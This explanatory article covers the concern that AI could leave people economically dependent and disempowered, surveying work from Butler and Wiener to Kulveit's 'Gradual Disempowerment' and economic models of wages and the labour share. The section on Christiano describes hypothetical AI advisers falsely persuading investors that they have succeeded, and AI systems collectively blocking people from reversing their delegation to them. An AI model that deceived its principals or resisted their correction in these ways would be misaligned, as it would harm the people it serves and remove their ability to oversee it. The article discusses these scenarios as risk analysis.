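# The concern that AI will make people economically dependent on systems they do not control

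## What the concern is and where it comes from

Economic dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) means that people rely on AI systems for their income, for the things they buy, or for the decisions that shape both. The concern is that as AI takes over more of the work and decisions in an economy, people may become unable either to control the systems or to manage without them, while the economy needs less and less human work. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers have all written about parts of this concern, and the basic idea is older than the computer. Unlike a machine uprising, which is the more familiar fear, this loss of control can happen slowly and without any machine that seeks power.

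A small version of the problem has already occurred in accounting. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm that used software to keep the books on fixed assets, the buildings, machines and other property a company holds for years. The software seemed to work well, but managers replaced it with a program that automated less. The firm's accountants discovered that they could no longer do the job, which caused major trouble for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues gave a fuller account of how the accountants lost the skill in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The more the accountants relied on the software, the less attention they paid to what it did. One told the researchers that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin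 of things." Workers and managers alike can fail to notice such a loss of skill.

The firm had the legal right to switch off its software and did so, but it had no one who could take over the work. The harm was limited because the firm could replace the program and still needed accountants.

### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of the subject tend to merge three claims: that people come to need automated systems, that the economy stops needing people, and that people cannot direct the systems they need. The accounting case supports only the first claim.

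A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Capital is what people own and use to produce income, such as machinery, buildings, computers and software. The labour share is the fraction of income in an economy or a sector that workers receive as wages and benefits; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. When people say that the economy may stop needing people, they usually mean that machines would do nearly all the tasks and the labour share would fall towards zero, which could affect even people who have never used an AI system.

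Farming shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. Norbert Wiener observed in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that wheat farmers had long depended on the mechanical reaper and that plantation owners were coming to depend on cotton-picking machines. Such a farmer needs the machine but controls it completely. The labourer it replaces has a different problem, because nobody now wants to buy his work, even though the machine's owner can still direct it.

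Dependence on its own is mostly harmless. Hardly any city household could produce its own electricity, and most would be in difficulty within days of losing it, yet few people think the power company controls them. Engineers know how to repair the grid. Customers can buy a generator or solar panels if the service gets bad enough, and they can vote for politicians who regulate the company. The company also needs their money. Losing a skill can be just as harmless. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give as examples typing, which displaced cursive handwriting, and automatic gearboxes, which spared drivers from learning to change gear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human life or human influence, likewise treats disempowerment as something that need not follow from dependence.

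A formula in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the same point for one person with an AI adviser. Slightly simplified, it reads:

disempowerment at time *t* = V(alone) − E[V(*t*)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have attained at the start with no adviser, and E[V(*t*)] is the value the person can expect while relying on one. Both are measured by the goals the person had at the outset. With a good adviser the result is negative, because the person is better off depending on the machine. Under the model's assumptions, however, the outcome the person could secure while ignoring the advice gets worse as the adviser's influence grows, even though the person's goals stay the same. Someone can therefore do well for years while their prospects without the adviser get worse.

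Dependence becomes risky when people lose the protections that electricity customers have, leaving them with no alternative to a system, no say in how it runs, and nothing that the system or its owners need from them in return. The modern argument relies most on the last of these conditions, which gets the least attention in everyday talk about technology.

### From Butler to Christiano

Samuel Butler saw why mutual need matters in 1863. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius", he proposed, at least half in jest, that machines were evolving and would succeed humans as the dominant race. He expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to live better than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

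Butler thought this comfort would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. If readers answered that this was impossible, Butler wrote, that proved "the mischief is already done". A whole civilisation would then have the same difficulty as the accounting firm. The letter later became the chapter "Book of the Machines" in his 1872 dystopia *Erewhon*, as John Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*.

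E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) depicts complete dependence on a machine. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Each person knows a small part of how it works, and no one understands the whole. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but is told that personal complaints to it must go through the committee she is already complaining to. Later that committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the civilisation dies when the Machine fails.

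Forster's characters have no alternative to the Machine and no say in how it runs. They keep one protection, which is that the Machine still depends on human attendants. Vashti's rebellious son Kuno recognizes its importance, saying, "if it could work without us, it would let us die." Nobody in the story plots this, and even the Central Committee only announces changes that it is yielding to itself.

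Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved the question from fiction to engineering. In his book he had predicted an abrupt and final end to the economy's demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) turned to whether people could control the machines. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such machines act faster than people can follow, he argued, so human criticism may come too late to be useful. Even people with the power to intervene may lack the information they need to use it, and so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could switch it off at any time, but might go bankrupt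 under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its best-known recent form before 2025. In his March 2019 post *What failure looks like*, he distinguished goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing wealth on paper or reducing reported crimes, from goals that are hard to measure, such as gaining real control over resources or reducing actual crime. He argued that because machine learning works by trial and error on an enormous scale, it should improve fastest on whatever people can measure. Companies would deliver profits and police forces would make people feel safe, but over time both would rely increasingly on manipulation. Investors would "own" shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers falsely persuaded them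 that they had succeeded.

Christiano did not expect an obvious moment of failure. He thought people would get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He returned to the problem in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, where he described 100 billion AI "employees" to whom people have delegated the world's work. He said that by then people would have no other options, and the collective system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

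His 2019 post, however, describes what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. It leaves open whether success would remove the danger.

### The argument in its fullest form

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, answer that it would not. Their paper appeared in January 2025, and a version followed at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "alignment" for the degree to which something satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to whole economies and states as well as to AI systems. Put in plain words, the argument has six premises:

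1. The large systems that shape people's lives, above all economies, states and culture, broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two forces keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both forces weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
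4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system can worsen drift in the others, for instance when companies turn economic power into political influence.
6. If the drift goes far enough in all of them, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they cannot keep themselves alive.

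The argument depends mostly on the premise about the two forces, which Kulveit and colleagues explain with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, keep a long supply chain running. She directs none of these people. The chain serves her because she has money, which she gets mainly by doing work that somebody else wants. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, although economists now debate why its share has slipped. If AI does the work, wages stop being people's main source of money, and people lose influence as customers as well as workers.

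The same reasoning applies to governments. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and people can refuse to do these things. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and ran its offices and security forces on AI would need much less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue. Elections might continue, but they suspect that elections do less to keep a state responsive than its everyday need for cooperation does.

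Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as well as keep them in check. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Government support can also create a new dependence. If the state supports people who have lost their wages to AI, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. These examples show that such influence can be harmful, but not that it usually will be, so the argument is closer to a warning than to a prediction.

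This could happen even if every AI system faithfully followed its instructions. Managers adopt AI because their rivals do, governments adopt it because other governments do, and each adopter sees a benefit. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might unfold. A financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and its competitors copy it. Years later, a corporate board still has the authority to overrule its AI, but when it tries to, the share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy.

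### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Losing economic control could leave people comfortable or threaten their survival. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through shares, government payments or a basic income, but have less and less say in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that does very well in the statistics while almost all its activity goes to AI operations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop making goods that use a lot of resources and bring in little profit. Some pleasures, such as virtual entertainment, could stay cheap even then because they need far less land than food does.

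Butler's contented horses and dogs are an early illustration of the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues instead compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Such comfort lasts only as long as someone finds it worth providing. People disagree about whether the comfortable version counts as a disaster. 80,000 Hours allows that people flourishing under the management of benevolent AI could look like a utopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as a failure even if people remain numerous and prosperous, but defines it as losing meaningful influence with no realistic means of getting it back.

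### Which premises can be tested

Several of the premises are empirical, and some can already be tested by measurement. Statisticians track how far an economy relies on human work through wages, employment and the labour share. Kulveit and colleagues want them to add AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision. If AI spread widely through the economy and these figures hardly moved, the premise that it displaces human work and thought would be doubtful. Researchers can also look for drift in individual cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's real use of AI chatbots, describes one way that small losses might add up. If people working with AI produce work that reflects their values less well than their unaided work would, and they outcompete those who work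 without it, both of which researchers could check, then more and more of the economy's output will fit human values badly.

Other parts are hard to test. Whether today's economies and states "broadly" serve people depends partly on whose interests one thinks count. Nobody can observe in advance whether a loss of influence will be permanent. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, and one reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might help people avoid them.

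The most important premise, and the hardest to test, is that institutions serve people largely because institutions need them. If institutions instead serve people mainly because of laws, elections and habit, people could lose their jobs and keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge how much this need matters, since every society so far has needed its people. The closest evidence comes from states that needed their citizens' work and taxes somewhat less than others did.

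## How automation changes wages and labour's share of income

How much an economy needs people's work shows up in two numbers that are easy to confuse. The wage is what a worker earns for an hour or a year of work. The labour share compares workers as a group with the owners of capital. An identity connects them:

wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose automation cuts the labour share by a tenth. The average wage still rises by 8% if output per worker rises by a fifth, but it falls by more than 5% if output per worker rises by only a twentieth.

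People could grow richer while the economy needs their work less, because wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The wage determines what a worker can buy, but the labour share better measures how much production depends on workers, at least in a competitive economy where firms pay workers what they add to output. If the labour share is 60%, output falls by about 0.6% when one worker in a hundred stops working. If the share is 1%, output falls by only about 0.01%.

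### Automation one task at a time

Economists usually analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 onwards. In the model, production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

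If an economy has 100 tasks, each accounting for 1% of spending, and workers do 60 of them, the labour share is 60%. If machines then take over six of the workers' tasks, the money firms spent on those wages goes to the machines' owners, and the labour share drops to 54%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. Korinek, Jones and colleagues point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that the drop is just as large when the machines are barely cheaper than the workers.

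The productivity effect, by contrast, raises demand for labour. When automation lowers the cost of tasks, goods become cheaper, people buy more, and firms need more work done on the 54 tasks that still require a person. In this example the wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 11%, because 60 divided by 54 is about 1.11. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers but saves firms too little to offset the lost demand for labour.

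New tasks for people can restore some of labour's lost share. Web developers and data scientists, for example, do work that nobody did a century ago. If three new human tasks replace three old machine tasks, the labour share in the example recovers to 57%, and output per worker has to grow by only about 5% for the wage to rise. The long-run outcome depends heavily on how many such tasks appear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a computer model of an economy as AI spreads through it. In the model, the labour share settles at about 40% with no new tasks and at about 60% when new tasks balance automation.

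New tasks could run out, though. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into far smaller pieces than a job description does. The seemingly new occupation of writing chatbot prompts, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting a text, reading the answer, judging it and deciding whether to try again, all things people did long before chatbots existed. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, machines that could reproduce all of them could do both current and future tasks.

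Wages also depend on how quickly the economy can add machines. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, consider a scenario for the start of 2030 in which AI can help with 30% of the work people do, firms use it in 40% of those instances, and it makes each one about 36% cheaper. If investors supplied all the capital that firms wanted at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 5.5% higher than without AI. If capital grows more slowly, firms bid up the price of renting it, and the wage is only 1.9% higher, because about two thirds of the workers' gain goes to the owners of capital instead. If capital grows more slowly still, the wage can fall.

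### What more capital does to pay

A simpler formula shows what happens as machines multiply. Economists call it a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution, and it combines capital *K* and labour *L* into output *Y*:

Y = (0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms swap capital for labour. For example, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, the elasticity is 2 (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). The weight of 0.4 on capital is illustrative and makes the initial labour share 60%.

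Hold labour at 1 and let capital rise from 1 to 10. Output starts at 1.00 and the wage at 0.60 whatever the elasticity. They end up far apart:

| Elasticity | Output when capital is 10 | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.48 | 1.12 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.60 | 0.60 | 13% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, firms have little use for extra machines unless they also have extra people to run them. If the number of machines grows tenfold, the rent on each machine falls by a factor of 100 relative to the wage, and the owners' income relative to the workers' falls to a tenth of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, the relative rent falls by a factor of only 3.2, so the owners' relative income more than triples.

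The wage and the labour share can therefore move in opposite directions. In the row for an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from 60% to 32% while the wage nearly doubles, from 0.60 to 1.12. Conversely, a war that destroyed nine tenths of the machines in that economy would raise the labour share and make the workers poorer.

Korinek and colleagues describe how AI could cause the same divergence. In their most extreme scenario, whose likelihood they do not estimate, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, while GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been. Pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, because the model excludes robots and the economy needs more electricians and builders. Nearly one in five of the office and professional workers is unemployed.

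In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that wages and labour's share of income have already diverged. They prove that a competitive economy has a wage-maximising labour share, which depends only on capital per worker, and estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they study. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. The size of that effect is somewhat suspect because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the answer. The result also assumes that technology drives the decline in labour's share. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if firms instead use market power to take a larger share of income, wages fall along with labour's share.

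More capital never lowers the wage in the table, even when machines are perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that this holds in any economy with just two inputs where doubling both doubles output and each extra machine adds no more output than the last. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. Those with a different mix raise natives' total pay, though natives in the occupations the immigrants do best may earn less.

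Automation lowers average wages only under further conditions. Investors might buy robots instead of equipment that makes workers productive, because robots earn higher returns. Workers would then have fewer tools than before. Land and raw materials could also hold wages back, since people and machines would compete for a fixed supply.

### How easily capital replaces workers today

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1, and Albrecht describes most of them as well below 1. Trammell and Korinek also consider capital and labour complements today. Autor and Kausik cite studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5. They estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other countries combined, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. If the elasticity is below 1, building more machines of the existing kinds should have raised the labour share. But the measured share has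 fallen in many countries, so something other than the quantity of capital must explain the fall.

These numbers describe ordinary machinery and buildings, a limitation that *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes when applying them to AI. One of the few attempts to measure AI separately is *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026), by Luduvice and Pinheiro, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They used the prices of AI chips, adjusted for performance, to calculate that the US stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of highly skilled workers and their equipment, so AI looked more like a tool for skilled workers than a replacement for them. But AI capital in 2024 was still worth less than 5% of the value of buildings and other structures, so the estimate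 is weak evidence about what happens when AI can do much more.

The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers could rise because it depends on what machines can do. A firm that buys a second loom needs a second weaver, unless the loom can also do the weaver's work. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy needs every task, and more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Yet once machines can do enough of the tasks, an extra machine and an extra worker become interchangeable, however strongly the tasks depend on each other. Past estimates of the elasticity come from periods when machines could do far fewer tasks than that.

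*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which firms accumulate AI alongside ordinary capital. In this model, better AI lowers wages only if AI replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. If AI did become easier to substitute for labour, labour's share of income would probably fall well before wages did.

### If machines could do every task

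Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough computing capacity, or compute. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen to pay in an economy that had developed AGI. Restrepo, who also worked on the task model, is now at Yale and has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every task with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing without limit.

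He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design and the work of judges as examples, and thinks his own profession, academic economics, may be one too.

Machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. If only people did one of them, their limited number would hold back the rest of the economy, and the price of that work would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. Many economists expect people to keep an important role by specialising in whatever they do relatively best, even if machines are better at everything. Restrepo replies that this breaks down when only one side of the trade keeps growing, because a fixed number of people cannot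 supply an essential input to an economy that grows without limit.

People would still earn something. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work takes a certain amount of compute to copy. Firms would pay her up to the cost of that compute, because hiring her frees it for another use, but no more. Firms have not replaced supplementary workers because their wages are lower than the cost of replacing them. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy and stay below this ceiling.

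In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where *Q* is the economy's total compute and *H* is the compute it would take to reproduce everything that people do. When some work is supplementary, the share can be lower but not higher. The share tends to zero because *Q* grows and *H* does not.

Restrepo uses the human brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, as a stand-in for the compute AI would need to do a person's work. At the top of that range, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second, so if total compute reached 10³⁰, the labour share could be at most 0.8%. The world's computers today total about 10²¹, a billionth of that amount of compute. If compute doubled every ten months, which Trammell and Korinek report as the recent pace for the stock of Nvidia's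 AI chips, it would reach 10³⁰ in about 25 years. With the lowest figure for the brain, the labour share would drop below 1% after about 16 years. Both estimates depend on compute continuing to grow this fast and on AI needing about as much of it as a brain does.

In *Discussion* (2025), a published comment on the paper, Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian of MIT FutureTech doubt the first of these assumptions. They note that microprocessors got 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown, with gains equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute for training language models between 2014 and 2023, but algorithms have limits too. A machine that can do a job may also cost too much to use. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that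 people would remain cheaper for some of the work for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. On this view, the long transition to full automation may matter more than the final outcome.

Albrecht raises a similar objection from the investors' side, arguing that the labour share can fall a long way without reaching zero. It reaches zero only if people keep adding capital forever, which they will do only while the return, after wear and obsolescence, stays above the 3% to 5% a year that he thinks savers require. Rapid progress in AI lowers that return by making last year's chips obsolete, so capital's share of income could level off at 60% or 70%. Perfect substitution need not make labour worthless, although Albrecht treats it as a separate route to a zero labour share for that reason. In the last row of the table, machines replace people perfectly and the wage is still 0.60.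 The labour share falls there because capital has grown, so reaching zero would again depend on returns staying high enough for people to keep investing.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model of the transition to full automation, wages rise and then fall. The model ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. While machines can do only simple tasks, automating one more raises wages, because capital spreads to a new use and workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, where they have plenty of machinery to support them. As fewer tasks remain for humans, workers crowd into them and each adds less to output, so wages fall. Eventually it becomes profitable to move some workers back to tasks that machines can do, and from then on workers earn only what a machine would earn for the same work.

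In this model, the turning point depends on how much capital there is relative to labour. If capital is ten times as abundant as labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do ten elevenths (91%) of all tasks. In one illustration with strongly complementary tasks, wages rise steeply until about 80% of tasks are automatable, then fall by about 85%, starting when around 83% of tasks are automatable. Just before the peak, a worker judging by wages alone would conclude that automation was beneficial.

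Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting from a labour share of 66%. In the business-as-usual scenario, 1% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, harder tasks always remain, and wages and output both keep growing at roughly the pace of the past century. In two others, machines can do every task after either 20 years or 5, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about 3 years. In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they recover from around year 9, when the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

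The effect of automation on wages depends on how fast it proceeds relative to the building of capital. In one model, with an endless supply of harder tasks and the chosen parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above about 18% a year, the supply of machines cannot keep up, and wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings and stay there. Slowing automation could therefore raise wages in the scenarios that end in AGI, but it would also mean losing a growing amount of output.

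The initial rise in wages is a fairly robust result, but the depth of the later fall depends on which version of the formula is used. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same historical data fit versions that give different wages under full automation, and that data from a partly automated economy cannot be used to tell which version is right. Scarce resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek.

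This seems to contradict Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could work as they did in the old economy and earn the same wages. If wages outside were lower, moving people into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. The proof fails if the people in the zone also need land or energy that AI firms want, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

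The two results differ mainly in their starting point. The old economy in the proof has no automation by computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, with the amount of capital held fixed, the wage is the same with no automation as with complete automation, and the hump in wages lies between them. Today's workers are somewhere on that hump. Thompson and colleagues raise this objection to Restrepo, writing that it is unclear whether workers would benefit from going from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that firms would keep paying workers what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

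The gains and losses would reach workers at different times. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, Restrepo expects total wages to rise and workers to move out of automated tasks gradually. If compute is plentiful and each advance in software spreads immediately, pay would jump up and down. People with skills that machines can't yet match would earn large premiums for a time. Once machines can do the last task in an occupation, the premium would disappear, and its workers would have nowhere else to use their skill.

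### Whether people would pay for human-made goods

Some work may survive because customers want a person to do it. Concert-goers, for example, may pay to hear a human violinist even if a robot could play flawlessly. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators value human struggle and achievement. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo is less convinced that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether people would still insist on a human one.

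The economist Philip Trammell gives the idea its sharpest form in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by a research organisation. He supposes that people get satisfaction *u* from machine-made goods *K* and human-made goods *L* as follows:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, labour's share of income rises as machines multiply, even though people have no special preference for human-made goods. Those goods can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with 10 for machine-made goods. But satisfaction from each kind levels off as people get more of it, and prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit adds. With labour (*L*) fixed at 1, the labour share is about 12% when capital (*K*) is 2, about 52% when *K* is 5 and about 99% when *K* is 10. By then, more machine-made goods would add almost no satisfaction, so people spend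 nearly all their money on human-made goods.

Forethought's essay explains why standard models tend to leave out this possibility. Output in these models is usually a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines, so labour has to remain essential for making machines as well as for concerts. People in these models also divide their spending in the same way however rich they become, which rules out luxuries such as the human-made goods in Trammell's example. When *K* is 5 in that example, someone with less than about two fifths of the average budget buys none of these goods, while a very rich person spends up to five sixths of their budget on them.

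Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, partly because human work would not be the only thing in short supply. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and anything under a patent would stay scarce too. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while all of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1%, with wages in that sector amounting to less than 0.6% of GDP. Other goods, such as armies and lawyers, stay valuable however many there are, because buyers want more than their rivals have. Some people might also never tire of spending on a longer life or on philanthropy.

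Time is another obstacle, because listening to a human musician takes up an evening, and the better the alternatives become, the more a listener gives up by spending it that way. Trammell thinks many people already prefer a ride in a Waymo, a self-driving taxi, to one with a human driver, and that rich people with this preference would turn down a human driver even if the ride were free. If machines offer experiences that are better in every respect except that no human made them, the human version can lose all its value.

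His main reason is that people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day earn nearly all income, because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while the population would limit the number of singers. Singers still earn almost none of it, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Products with loyal customers also lose share to new ones. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, although nobody else can make it. Advanced AI could invent new goods faster than people ever have, and machines would make them.

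Trammell admits that he is reasoning by analogy, and demand for human work may differ from demand for a brand of soda. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs that play far better. He grants that even an enormous effort might fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to watching the footballer Lionel Messi. On balance, he thinks this preference for humans will slow the decline of the labour share but not reverse it.

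Even if labour's share of income stopped falling, it could settle below 5%, or a few star performers could earn most of it. Either way, ordinary workers would be in much the same position as if it had fallen to zero. Those who did find customers would depend on the tastes of people with money to spend, most of which would by then come from owning machines.

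## Why labour's share of income has fallen

Labour's share of income in the United States began falling about two decades before today's AI systems existed. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly series, which starts in 1947, the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), but had fallen to 53.7% by the first quarter of 2026. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, then a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), and 52.7% in the third, according to revised figures published on 8 December (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

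Small changes in this series mean little, because the Bureau revises it as better data arrive. Its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site. By June it had lowered that to 53.7%, the figure Quartz (2026) reported. That revision of 0.4 points is much larger than a change of a tenth of a point between two quarters, but far smaller than the drop of about 11 points since 2000.

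The series covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. News reports often describe it more broadly, as when Phillips calls it a share of national income and Crosby a share of GDP. Including government would raise the figure, since governments pay wages but make no profit. Housing would lower it, since a house yields income for decades with hardly any labour.

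A broader measure divides the pay and benefits of all employees by gross domestic income, which is everything that people, firms and governments earn from the country's production. By this measure employees received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) makes the same comparison with 1929. The comparison is slightly misleading because far more Americans worked for themselves then, on farms and in small shops, and their earnings do not count as employees' pay.

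The statement by Kulveit and colleagues that labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century is a fair description of the United States in the twentieth century, but it has been out of date for more than a decade. The income of unincorporated businesses was about 13% of the total in 1929 and is about 7% now. If two thirds of it is pay for the owners' work, a common assumption, then labour received roughly 58% in 1929 and receives roughly 54% today. The Bureau's series stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, reported by EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

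### Pay and productivity

The labour share equals real hourly pay divided by output per hour, or productivity, so it falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay. The percentage fall is roughly the gap between the two growth rates. The economist Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, sets out the same rule in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, published in his newsletter, econjared.

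In the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change, so productivity also grew by 4.9%. Hourly pay rose 2.8%, or 1.0% after inflation. Productivity therefore grew nearly four points faster than real pay at an annual rate. Over a single quarter, that gap reduces labour's share of income by just under 1%, or half a percentage point on a share of about 53%.

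This is only an approximation, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for consumer prices, while the exact rule uses the prices of what businesses sell. We also can't check it by subtracting 52.7% from the 52.8% announced in September, because the Bureau has since revised its second-quarter figures. Over the year to September, productivity grew 2.4% and real pay grew 0.7%, so workers could buy slightly more than a year earlier even though their share of income fell.

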